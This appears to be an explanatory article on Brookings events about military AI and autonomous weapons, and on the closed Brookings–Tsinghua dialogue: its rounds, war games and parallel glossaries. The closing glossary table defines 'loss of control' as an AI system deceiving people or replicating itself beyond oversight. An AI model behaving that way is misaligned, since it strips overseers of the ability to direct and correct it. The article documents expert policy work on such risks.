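# Brookings Foreign Policy events on military AI, arms control and US–China security

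## Who runs these events, and what kinds are there?

The Brookings Institution is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C. Its Foreign Policy program, one of five research programs, studies war, diplomacy and relations between the major powers. The program holds public events on autonomous weapons, military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and security competition between the United States and China. Since October 2019 it has also held closed talks on AI and national security with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The members of this Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are American and Chinese experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments.

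Many of the program's scholars have worked in government. In a brochure for donors, Brookings (2019) counted more than 40 resident scholars and another four dozen nonresident affiliates, and said the program's scholars had served at the National Security Council, the State Department or the Defense Department under every president since Franklin D. Roosevelt. Colin Kahl, who has led the American side of the dialogue, was undersecretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration before joining Brookings.

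### The Talbott Center

The Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology (the Talbott Center), a unit of the Foreign Policy program, covers weapons and defense technology. According to Brookings' *About the Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology*, its scholars work on American strategy and alliances, defense policy and strategic weapons, and armed groups and criminal networks. Military AI falls under defense policy, where the center studies how new technology will affect competition with Russia and China. The center also hosts serving military officers as fellows. In January 2026 Brookings listed two colonels among them, one from the US Air Force and one from the Japan Air Self-Defense Force.

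Brookings' description of the center gives no founding date. The center probably grew out of the Center for 21st Century Security and Intelligence, which Brookings launched within its Foreign Policy program on March 12, 2013 (Brookings, 2013). Peter W. Singer, who had written a bestselling book on robots in war, led that earlier center. It had an arms control initiative and a defense team under Michael O'Hanlon, who now directs the Talbott Center. The shared people and projects suggest that this is one body under successive names, though that is an inference. The November 2019 donor brochure still used the 2013 name, but by about 2021 Brookings was using the name Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology.

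Brookings renamed the center after Strobe Talbott, the institution's president from 2002 to 2017, in connection with a $15 million gift to the Foreign Policy program from Phil Knight, a Brookings trustee and co-founder of Nike. Brookings described the gift as its largest commitment from an individual donor to a single research program. The money endowed the Knight chair in defense and strategy and supported the center for five years. The renaming probably dates from 2021 or 2022, because John R. Allen was president at the time of the gift and Brookings' *2022 Annual Report* (2022) describes a change of leadership already under way. O'Hanlon was the first holder of the Knight chair and is also director of research for the whole Foreign Policy program.

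Brookings' AI and National Security workstream has two stated goals. The first is to understand how AI affects international and domestic security, including how it will shape competition between great powers and whether it will strengthen or weaken authoritarian regimes. The second is to develop guidelines for the responsible use of AI by armed forces in lethal weapons, logistics, and command and control (the systems through which commanders direct their forces). The workstream covers the same subject as the Talbott Center, but Brookings' description does not place it under that center, and several other units work on the same questions.

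### The neighboring units

The John L. Thornton China Center also belongs to the Foreign Policy program. It studies US–China relations and China's internal development, and Brookings' *About Foreign Policy* lists "track II dialogues" among the meetings it hosts. Its director, Ryan Hass, is a former official who worked on China policy. He comments publicly on the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue more regularly than anyone else.

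The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology (AIET) Initiative aims for good governance of new technologies and draws on scholars from all five of the institution's research programs, according to Brookings' *About AIET*. The Talbott Center often works with it. Two of the initiative's leaders, Chris Meserole and Jessica Brandt, took part in Brookings' *The geopolitics of generative AI* (2023), a webinar with two outside specialists in technology policy. Meserole had earlier helped start the dialogue with Tsinghua.

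The Center for Technology Innovation is part of a different program, Governance Studies. It covers technology policy in general, but its topics overlap with those of Foreign Policy. On March 12, 2019, the center hosted a discussion at Brookings on AI in the United States and China, with a Foreign Policy fellow on the panel. According to the transcript (Brookings, 2019), the moderator thanked Intel for funding the forum, and one panelist headed Intel's legal team in China. Mark MacCarthy, a nonresident senior fellow at the center, discussed official US–China talks on AI in the German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks*. A search of Brookings for "US–China AI" will therefore return work from at least two programs, and only part of it concerns the military.

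### Who runs the dialogue with Tsinghua?

The Foreign Policy program and CISS convene the US–China AI dialogue, Kahl said when he opened a webinar on January 10, 2025. He also said he had headed the US delegation "for the past couple of years" (transcript of Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). Kahl was then a scholar at the Talbott Center, where Brookings had appointed him to a post from October 1, 2023 (Brookings, 2023), but the center does not run the dialogue. Hass, from the China Center, moderated the webinar and thanked Kahl for leading the dialogue. They had also written about it together in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

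Kahl led the American delegation in January 2025, but it is less certain who leads it now. By January 2026 he had become a nonresident senior fellow. In July 2026 Hass interviewed R. David Edelman, who directs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is a nonresident senior fellow in the China Center. Edelman had just described the dialogue on stage at a United Nations conference in Geneva with Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS. In the interview transcript, Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass calls Xiao Edelman's "Chinese counterpart". That may mean that Edelman has succeeded Kahl, but neither Hass nor Edelman said so, and Hass may have meant only that the two shared a stage. By mid-2026 the delegation's public representatives, Edelman and Hass, both came from the China Center.

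### Public events and closed talks

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. An example is the AI dialogue that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to launch when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) recounts. Track II talks, such as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, are between experts and former officials who do not represent their governments. Edelman argued for Track II because people outside government have time for long studies that officials lack, and can try out ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". He conceded that such talks can never claim more access than official ones. Hass said he had met skepticism about Track II both inside government and since leaving it.

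The dialogue has to be private to stay deniable, so it leaves a very different record from the public events. Those are lectures, panels and webinars, held in the Brookings building on Massachusetts Avenue, online, or both. In 2018, the Foreign Policy program hosted the fifth annual Justice Stephen Breyer lecture on international law in person at Brookings. It dealt with autonomous weapons and included a keynote by a law professor and a panel with an ethicist and a retired Air Force general, among others. The 2024 Knight Forum, a half-day of talks on defense that touched on AI, had in-person and online audiences, and Brookings took questions from online viewers by email and on Twitter. Other organizations sometimes advertise the events. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group, published a notice, *US defense innovation and great power deterrence*, for a hybrid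 Brookings panel with two Talbott Center speakers.

Outsiders register to attend on the event's page on the Brookings website, which has a separate link for watching online. Two such pages, Brookings' *How China and the US will regulate AI models for safety* (2026) and Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), announced online discussions for October 6 and November 23, 2026. Both discussions concern civilian regulation and official diplomacy more than weapons. Newspapers cover some of the events. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) apparently reports on the October discussion.

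Brookings often posts a recording and a transcript after an event, but the transcripts can contain errors. Brookings labels the January 2025 transcript as automated and "minimally reviewed", and asks readers to check it against the recording. The transcript sometimes has "air" for "AI" and "track to" for "Track II". More seriously, it puts some of the moderator's questions under Kahl's name, although Xiao begins her answer to one of them by greeting "Ryan". The recording is more reliable for quoting speakers and identifying them.

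The closed talks have no registration page or audience questions, so the public learns about them from the two hosts and the participants. CISS (2026) published a short notice about the dialogue's fourteenth round, held in Munich on February 11 and 12, 2026. The notice listed the place, dates, attendance (over 40 people from the two teams) and topics, including the misuse of AI by non-state actors and the meaning of "loss of control", but attributed no view to any person or to either side. More detail appears when the teams publish their work, such as the glossary of AI terms released in August 2024, or when participants write under their own names. The hosts' different titles for the dialogue create a practical difficulty, as Brookings refers to AI and *national* security and CISS to AI and *international* security.

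The table lists the main events from 2018 to late 2026, with the closed rounds whose timing Brookings or CISS has announced.

| Date | Title | Organizer | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Fifth annual Justice Stephen Breyer lecture on international law | Foreign Policy | In person |
| March 12, 2019 | Discussion of AI in the United States and China | Center for Technology Innovation | In person |
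| October 2019 | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, first round | Foreign Policy and CISS | Closed |
| July 19, 2023 | The geopolitics of generative AI | AIET Initiative | Webinar |
| 2024 | Knight Forum | Foreign Policy | In person and online |
| January 10, 2025 | How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China? | Foreign Policy | Webinar |
| February 2025 (as announced) | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, twelfth round | Foreign Policy and CISS | Closed |
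| February 11–12, 2026 | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, fourteenth round | Foreign Policy and CISS | Closed |
| July 1, 2026 | From Geneva: AI, security, and US-China dialogue | Thornton China Center | Podcast |
| October 6, 2026 | How China and the US will regulate AI models for safety | Brookings | Online |
| November 23, 2026 | What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue? | Brookings | Online |

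### Terms that recur at the meetings

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The US Defense Department uses much the same definition. An example is a drone that circles over an area, detects an enemy radar's signal and dives on the radar without anyone approving the strike. A weapon can meet this definition without using modern AI.

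Three phrases describe a person's role in a weapon's operation. With a human *in* the loop, someone must approve each action, as when a drone's software marks a vehicle but an officer must order the shot. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while someone supervises and can stop it, as when a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor intervenes. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody has a part in the action, as with the radar-hunting drone if its operators cannot call it back. The ship's gun and the radar-hunting drone are both autonomous weapons under the definition above, so a listener cannot know from the word "autonomous" alone whether anyone could have stopped the shot.

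Arms control is an agreement between states to limit or ban weapons or their use. The New START treaty of 2010, for example, capped the deployed strategic nuclear warheads of the United States and Russia at 1,550 each. A confidence-building measure leaves both sides' weapons as they are but uses notification or an exchange of information to lower the risk that one side will misread the other. The emergency channel for AI incidents, one of the subjects of the November 2026 discussion, would be such a measure.

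The difference affects what people expect from talks with China. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The Brookings article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which MacCarthy co-wrote, objects that this treats a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation.

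## What have speakers at the public events argued about military AI?

On April 5, 2018, three speakers at Brookings debated whether international law should ban autonomous weapons, a few days before diplomats met in Geneva to discuss them. Later events covered more practical questions, such as how many cheap drones the United States needs to deter China and whether a company may limit how the Pentagon uses its software.

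### The 2018 lecture on autonomous weapons

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law at the University of Notre Dame, gave the fifth Breyer lecture, transcribed in Brookings' *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2018). She supported a legal requirement for meaningful human control over weapons. The phrase roughly means that a person makes an informed decision about each use of force, but people disagree about its exact meaning.

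O'Connell began with a point on which both sides in Geneva agreed, that nobody can hold a robot accountable for a mistake. She said the law of armed conflict cannot function unless someone answers for mistakes, so a person must have some role. The two sides disagreed about how to regard autonomous weapons. Some military lawyers see an autonomous weapon as simply the next drone. It spares soldiers, and it may follow the law of war more consistently than people do because it does not tire, lose its temper or want revenge. Others, including a former president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, see it as a revolution that will bring more danger and more loss of life.

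The two groups want very different amounts of control. O'Connell called the American version "light". The Defense Department asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and one Army lawyer had suggested making a person in or near the loop jointly liable with the robot. Campaigners such as Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who helped found Stop Killer Robots, want the "heavy" version. Under Sharkey's standard, a commander must fully understand the particular attack, have time to think about its significance, and be able to notice unexpected changes and call the attack off. Some weapons already in service might fail that test. O'Connell had argued in 2010 that a person must be able to abort any attack before impact, and then realized what this would mean for Iron Dome, Israel's missile defense system.

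O'Connell accepted that positive law, the rules to which states have consented, probably does not stop states from developing the weapons. Nobody had shown that the technology could not meet the existing rules. She therefore turned to natural law, which in her view binds states whether or not they consent. Her main authority was the Martens Clause, a nineteenth-century provision under which "the principles of humanity" and the public conscience limit new weapons. She said the clause binds only if a global trend emerges in favor of the principle, and she thought one had. Twenty-two states supported a ban, and 126 founders and chief executives of robotics and AI companies had written to ask the negotiators to prevent an arms race. She expected the resulting norm to reach further than a treaty, because Chinese researchers would hear of it from colleagues abroad even if China never signed.

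The trend is the weakest part of this argument. O'Connell's evidence for it was mostly public and expert opinion, and Bruce Jones, then head of the Foreign Policy program, had just told the audience that the Chinese he met in Beijing did not share America's "normative starting point". She also predicted that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, would adopt a protocol or at least a declaration that November. They adopted no protocol. In 2019 they endorsed eleven nonbinding principles, and in 2023 they told their expert group to draft elements of an instrument, whose legal form they left open, in time for a review conference in November 2026.

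Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics at Delft University of Technology, agreed with O'Connell that nobody should delegate the choice to kill to a fully autonomous machine, and had helped write a statement for the European Commission that took this position. But he treated ethics mainly as a matter of design. He described a modern weapon as a system of software, operators, communications, manuals and incentives, which its designers can arrange so that someone remains responsible. He said this is difficult because our idea of responsibility comes from simple cases, like one man punching another, and fits badly where many people each contribute a little to a distant harm. O'Connell replied that product liability already deals with bad designers. She also distinguished holding a designer responsible when a defensive system fails by accident from doing so when a weapon kills people unlawfully.

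Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force major general and former deputy head of its legal corps, opposed a ban. He said the law of war already applies to every weapon, and a ban on one technology reflects only the state of that technology when the ban is written. He cited the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which lets an army use a weapon that incinerates a soldier but forbids one designed to blind him, although researchers at Dunlap's university were developing bionic eyes. He also recalled that states had once written special limits for submarines and then ignored them in wartime.

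Dunlap wanted a norm for testing. He argued that a commander should have a reasonable basis to believe that a weapon will work as intended, and lawfully, in the situation at hand. If testing cannot show this, the armed forces should not field the weapon. He thought a treaty was neither necessary nor obtainable. A Brookings commentary the following week, *How can international law regulate autonomous weapons?*, describes him as advocating new CCW protocols on testing, which is more than he said on stage. It also objects that no one can guarantee what a machine-learning system will do in a situation it has not encountered before, a point nobody pressed at the event. This is a serious problem for Dunlap, since his whole alternative to a ban depends on testing.

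On accountability, he disputed the premise that O'Connell had presented as common ground. He said international law does not require that a court be able to convict an individual before a weapon counts as lawful. The state that uses the weapon is responsible, he said, although the doctrine may need adjusting.

Dunlap also made a moral argument. O'Connell had told the audience to ask their friends what they thought of killer robots. Dunlap suggested asking them instead how they would feel if a daughter in the Army died doing something a machine could have done as well. He argued that soldiers under fire often shoot back at a general area, while a machine with no fear of being hit could choose its targets more carefully. Not using one might even become illegal, he said, because the first protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to choose the means that best protect civilians.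 (He cited Article 51; the duty is in Article 57.) These arguments assume a machine that can recognize civilians at least as well as a soldier can, and Dunlap acknowledged that the learning weapons under discussion did not yet exist.

The two lawyers also disagreed about O'Connell's wish to move research money toward defense. Dunlap called the distinction between offense and defense a false one and asked whether a policeman's pistol is an offensive or defensive weapon. O'Connell answered that the law distinguishes between attacking and responding to an attack. Part of the disagreement arose because Dunlap was classifying weapons while O'Connell was classifying uses of force.

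The audience raised the principle of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Dunlap proposed running a system through one scenario after another until it judges at least as well as a reasonable commander. A doctoral student at Georgetown then observed that commanders apply proportionality and weapons do not, so a system that must apply it may not be a weapon. Dunlap said he was content to call it a "means or method" of warfare, since the legal result would be the same. His position is still odd in the way the student's point suggests, because it holds equipment to a standard written for the officer who uses it.

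### Cheap drones and deterrence

The Talbott Center held an online discussion of defense innovation and great power deterrence on November 14, 2022. The Brookings event page omits the year but describes the time as "almost two years into the Biden administration". Michael O'Hanlon moderated, and the speakers were Christian Brose, chief strategy officer of the weapons company Anduril, and David Ochmanek, a former Pentagon planner at the research organization RAND. FCNL, the Quaker lobby, also listed Caitlin Talmadge of the Talbott Center as a speaker. Brose had been on a similar Brookings panel, *The Future of High-Tech Warfare*, in 2020.

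According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brookings Panel*, Ochmanek said that the methods America used against Iraq, Serbia and Libya consistently fail in war games against China. The United States and its allies took five months to assemble their forces against Iraq in 1990, but they might have five days in a war with China, which could land 100,000 troops on Taiwan within two weeks. Fighter jets based in Japan would be "targets, not assets", because China has hundreds of missiles aimed at their airfield. He therefore praised Air Force work on cheap autonomous aircraft, especially those that can take off without a runway.

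Brose argued that the United States will not win a race to build ships, because China has more than half of the world's shipbuilding and the United States has less than five percent. He said the United States should instead produce weapons that it could have within two to four years, including low-cost autonomous ones that strike from a distance. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, described the goal as a force of "very large numbers of smaller, low-cost, autonomous systems" when it hosted a talk by Brose. Brose's employer sells autonomous weapons, so he had a commercial interest in the conclusion, but Ochmanek, who had no such interest, supported much of it.

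Ochmanek doubted that new weapons alone would deter China. He said the services also needed a plan for using them, but after three years of work the Joint Staff had "a pretty well-informed essay" and no blueprint for how to fight. He gave the services a D for where they had placed their forces. China was still building hundreds of accurate missiles a year. Escalation got less attention, at least in the press. Air & Space Forces Magazine's report quoted nothing from Talmadge and didn't address whether large numbers of uncrewed weapons would make a crisis more dangerous. They might if commanders risked a drone more readily than a pilot and the other side treated either as an attack.

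Two years later the Pentagon had a program of this kind, called Replicator. At Brookings' *2024 Knight Forum on Geopolitics*, Colin Kahl predicted that Replicator would strengthen deterrence around Taiwan and in the South China Sea within a couple of years. He urged the next administration to invest more in AI and autonomy, but acknowledged that retiring old equipment to pay for new weapons weakens the armed forces in the near term, which complicates deterrence. He said this in passing during a talk on defense spending and alliances.

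### Competition with China, as it looked in 2023

The July 2023 webinar on generative AI dealt with the technology behind such weapons. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Yale, said the conventional view was that China was at least two to three years behind the United States. That estimate is now well out of date. She attributed the gap to censorship, which limits both what Chinese models may produce and the data available to train them, and to American export controls, which had cut off the best chips. Chinese companies were getting around the controls by renting those chips from cloud providers.

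Chris Meserole thought two old American assumptions had failed. Washington had expected a richer China to support the international order, and had never expected it to match American technology. He also noted that Xi Jinping had told his armed forces to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027, but distinguished this from a decision to invade. Meserole expected the United States to extend its chip controls to investment, then to rented computers, and then to AI models, including ones that anyone can download. If the aim was to keep advanced AI from China, he argued, it made little sense to withhold chips while American investors funded Chinese chipmakers. Controlling models would require the government to test them before release, which it had always been reluctant to do.

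Sacks doubted that the investment rules would be broad, since officials could not agree on what counted as AI. Meserole conceded the difficulty, saying that the design behind AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, could also be used in military software, so a rule that covered one use would probably cover the other.

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, pointed out that the European Union's AI Act excludes military uses because the EU has no authority over national security. Meserole wanted agreed channels for crises. He cited the drone attack on Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq, when for a time nobody could be sure who had launched it. He also noted that China's speaker at a UN Security Council meeting the day before had said that humans should keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons, and he thought this was the best opening for an agreement. Presidents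 Biden and Xi later affirmed that principle in Lima in November 2024.

### Senator Kelly, Anthropic and the war with Iran

By the spring of 2026, Congress was considering rules for military AI while the United States was using it in a war. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, spoke at the Brookings event *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026). The transcript is dated Thursday, March 11, but March 11 was a Wednesday.

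Much of Kelly's talk was about jobs and electricity. His proposed AI Horizon Fund would collect money from AI companies, data center operators and other businesses that benefit from AI, and spend it on the power grid so that households do not pay for it through higher bills. On security, he proposed a bill directing the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting American AI systems from foreign theft. He also proposed dealing with military AI in the next defense authorization act, the annual law that sets defense policy.

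Kelly wanted a human in the loop, or at least monitoring, wherever possible. He accepted exceptions when speed was essential, and said the armed forces already make them. During the 1991 Gulf War, he saw American missiles pass overhead before the Iraqi radars they were meant to hit had been switched on, and each missile found its target by itself. He did not say who should decide when speed justifies an exception, which a law on the subject would need to specify.

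The immediate issue was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had objected to the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had cut ties in response. Elham Tabassi, who interviewed Kelly, said that a company's internal safety policy had in effect become a rule of engagement. Kelly thought that the two sides should have settled the matter before signing a contract, but that a contractor could reasonably set such limits.

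Thomas Wright, a Brookings scholar who had worked on the National Security Council under Biden, gave his understanding of Anthropic's position in the panel that followed. The company objected to surveillance on principle, but it objected to autonomous weapons because it did not yet understand or trust its technology enough to use it without a way to stop it. Wright agreed that companies should not decide defense policy. But he said the Pentagon could have moved its work gradually to other suppliers. Instead, it had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a step it had not taken against the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Pentagon had since narrowed the designation so that it covered only other companies' work for the Pentagon.

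Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, described the government's other option, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president require a company to accept and perform contracts. It is unclear whether the act can force a company to make something it does not already make, and an order to write code in a certain way might violate the First Amendment. Deeks saw some tension between using the act, which would treat Anthropic's product as a necessity, and using the first option, which would treat it as a hazard.

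Deeks was more concerned about secrecy. Much national security work is classified, and AI adds systems whose reasoning even their users cannot follow, a combination she called the "double black box". Congress might not learn how confident a system must be before it proposes a target, or whether a person reviews the proposal. She proposed a law on high-risk AI, modeled on the one for covert action, that would let Congress see what the executive is doing. She responded to the argument that China will accept fewer limits by saying that states follow the laws of war even when their enemies do not, and that allies may refuse to buy or fight alongside systems they distrust.

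Zachary Burdette of RAND said AI models' abilities had grown faster than their reliability, and that the armed forces should learn to make better decisions before trying to make faster ones. He also thought people overstated how much had changed, since America's forces still looked much as they had ten years earlier.

The speakers said little about the war with Iran, then in its second week, and nobody discussed a particular strike. Kelly expected to learn much later that AI had performed well in some cases and badly in others. Scott Anderson, the moderator, noted that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's model in the war while breaking with the company.

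Meserole had expected the chip controls to spread, but Wright said the Trump administration had relaxed them in 2025 in the hope of making China dependent on American chips, a theory he found "very farfetched". He thought global rules on AI were extremely unlikely, and Deeks largely agreed.

### From 2018 to 2026

In 2018 speakers debated whether states may build autonomous weapons at all, and they looked to Geneva for an answer. In 2026 the panel took military AI for granted and debated who sets its limits: the Pentagon, Congress or the company that supplies it. The relevant law was now American contract and procurement law. Reliability was a concern in both debates. Dunlap, who opposed a ban, said that nobody should field a weapon without good evidence that it will work as intended. According to Wright, Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons for much the same reason.

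The panels left out many of the people involved. No Chinese speaker took part in the 2018, 2022, 2023 or 2026 discussions, although all of them dealt with China's intentions. Xiao Qian of CISS joined the January 2025 webinar. In March 2026, neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon had a speaker on stage to explain its side. No campaigners for a ban spoke in 2018, though O'Connell described them and a Red Cross editor spoke from the audience. None of the panels included anyone from a place where American drones had carried out strikes.

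## How does the closed dialogue with Tsinghua University work?

The dialogue grew out of a special session on AI and its governance that CISS ran at the World Peace Forum, hosted by Tsinghua University in Beijing in July 2019. Afterward, Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could hold US–China talks on AI and national security. They held the first round that October. Xiao Qian described these origins at the webinar of January 10, 2025, and the transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025), is the fullest public account of how the talks work. Fu led the project with John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, according to the South China Morning Post.

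Chris Meserole, who helped set up the talks while he was at Brookings, feared an arms race in which the two sides barely communicated. He said that states arm because their rivals do, and that such build-ups can end in wars nobody wanted. AI had recently made startling progress, notably with AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Meserole also believed that norms form between two powers first and then spread, as he thought they had for nuclear nonproliferation. He therefore expected more from talks between the two leading AI powers than from an early attempt at a global agreement. The nuclear comparison is limited because, as David Edelman pointed out on Brookings' podcast in July 2026, no state has a monopoly on AI, which is largely an invention of private companies. A norm agreed between two governments could therefore fail to cover much of the technology.

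The dialogue's funding came from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. Forrest opened the webinar and traced the project to a conversation with "a very senior leader" about the danger of an unlimited arms race. He wants armed forces to adopt the rule "no harm to citizens", and thinks AI could help them keep it. Colin Kahl said the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo, but stressed that Brookings is independent and that the speakers' views were their own.

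### Fourteen rounds

Kahl counted 11 rounds by January 2025, and CISS counted 14 by June 2026. Xiao and Zhu (2024) wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the teams kept up two rounds a year even when relations between the governments were at their worst. They met online during the pandemic and otherwise mostly in third countries. Munich hosted the ninth, twelfth and fourteenth rounds, each in February.

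A similar meeting in Thailand in May 2024 was probably not one of the 14. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes American and Chinese experts discussing military AI there but mentions neither Brookings nor Tsinghua, and the ninth and tenth Brookings–Tsinghua rounds took place in February and June that year. The Thailand meeting was most likely part of a different Track II project. Its participants were finishing a set of standards for testing military AI, and in December 2024 American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed a white paper on the same subject, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), after nearly two years of Track II talks.

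For the tenth round, for example, more than 30 people met in Bali on June 16 and 17, 2024. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they compared their understanding of 23 terms, discussed the official talks that had begun in Geneva the month before, and worked in groups through a simulated crisis. Michael Sellitto, head of geopolitics and security at Anthropic, spoke in a session on the two countries' AI companies.

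The subjects have gradually moved away from weapons. Xiao and Zhu wrote that the teams began with AI-enabled weapons, discussing how they identify targets, what data they learn from and how they can comply with international law. At the Venice round in October 2024, the two main subjects were the catastrophic risks of advanced AI and disinformation, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In Dubai in November 2025, the teams discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Xiao and Zhu had expected the two governments to find general AI governance easier to discuss than military AI, and the experts may have found the same.

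The members keep in touch with their governments. Xiao and Zhu wrote that the two hosts invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists two retired senior colonels on the Chinese team and ends the list with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Xiao said at the webinar that China also has a pool of more than 20 experts who contribute but cannot attend every round, and that the Chinese group meets by itself between rounds.

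### Memos, dinners and war games

Meserole said the teams agreed at the outset to stay out of public view and published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years. This eased the pressure on participants, who didn't have to defend tentative ideas at home. But the secrecy also means that outsiders rely mostly on the participants' own later accounts of the early rounds.

Before the first rounds, each side sent the other memos on particular topics. Meserole thought the most valuable ones described how AI fails. If either side believes that the other does not understand these failures and is rushing ahead without safeguards, it has a reason to do the same. The memos showed that experts on both sides knew about the dangers, which Meserole said helped them argue against people who wanted to field military AI before it was ready. The memos could not show whether either country's armed forces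 acted on that knowledge.

The organizers also left time for dinners and private conversations. Meserole admitted that this sounds basic but called it "incredibly powerful" for building trust. The members had got to know one another in person before the pandemic, which he thought helped greatly when the talks moved online.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at the Hoover Institution, designed many of the scenarios. She began with simple hypotheticals meant to get people away from their scripts. The subjects included the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, AI-generated disinformation, and the connection between AI and nuclear use. Xiao and Zhu explained that the teams needed invented cases because there were few real ones. They also mentioned scenarios about autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and about large AI models that advise commanders in battle.

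Schneider made sure nobody could tell from a scenario whether the United States or China had caused the accident. Participants could then discuss how to prevent an accident neither country wanted without having to defend their own country. When they later met in person, mixed teams of Americans and Chinese played games in which they had to work out how an AI error in a conventional war might lead to escalation. The two sides also took turns writing the scenarios. Schneider said the choice of subject showed what each side feared most, and that the games revealed misperceptions and real disagreements as well as common ground.

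Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist who took part, came away thinking that AI would give commanders better information faster but also create uncertainty that could lead to escalation. Lu said almost everyone in the discussions insisted on keeping a human in the loop.

Leaving out the countries' names makes these conversations easier but also removes part of the problem. A former American official told DefenseScoop about a similar exercise in the series that met in Thailand. It used invented countries such as "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", and a faulty algorithm caused one country's weapon to kill the other's pilot. The players quickly realized that in a real confrontation between the United States and China, neither would believe the other's claim of an accident. Two teams can easily agree that nobody wants an accident, but it is harder to find evidence of one that a suspicious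 government would accept.

Participants reported trust among the members but uneven progress. Meserole spoke of "high trust", and Xiao thought the members had achieved their original aim of building understanding and trust. She also said that tension between the governments had limited their progress, and that each new round of sanctions made the talks harder. Edelman, speaking of the two governments, described the context as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Ryan Hass recalled meetings at which the teams seemed to make no progress, followed by sudden advances.

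### Why there are two glossaries

The teams found early on that they meant different things by basic terms. A joint working group on terminology held its first meeting by video on August 10, 2023 (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group*, 2023). The Chinese side proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, and by early 2024 the teams had agreed on how to interpret 25. They still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence, according to Xiao and Zhu.

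Xiao said a glossary of nuclear terms had encouraged them. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) published it jointly in 2022, after what she described as ten years of difficult discussions. She asked why China and the United States couldn't agree on such sensitive language when five governments had.

Each AI team wrote its own glossary, so *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025) is misleading when it calls the result "a shared glossary". The two sides might have agreed on a vague definition while still meaning different things by it. Brookings said the teams deliberately avoided this "lowest common denominator" and instead compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the working group, said the purpose was to understand why the two sides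 define things differently.

The American glossary, Brookings (2024), appeared on August 30, 2024. The American team added nine terms on March 15, 2025, and one more on January 20, 2026. Tsinghua CISS published the Chinese counterparts, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and two later installments on AI risks. For the first installment, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams discussed 20 terms in Munich and each defined nine. The second, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), covers only loss of control.

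None of the definitions is official, though both teams drew on government documents. Two professors at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, helped write the first Chinese glossary. The table shows three of the terms side by side.

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. | An "unacceptable" one is lethal, acts without any human control during its mission, cannot be stopped, kills regardless of circumstances or target, and learns in ways people cannot predict. An "acceptable" one remains under human control and lets people intervene at any time. |
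| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to ensure that their actions are lawful. Testing, design and training ensure that they can control the weapon. | People confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes. |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or replicates itself. | An AI system does not operate according to the goals people intended, *or* people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. |

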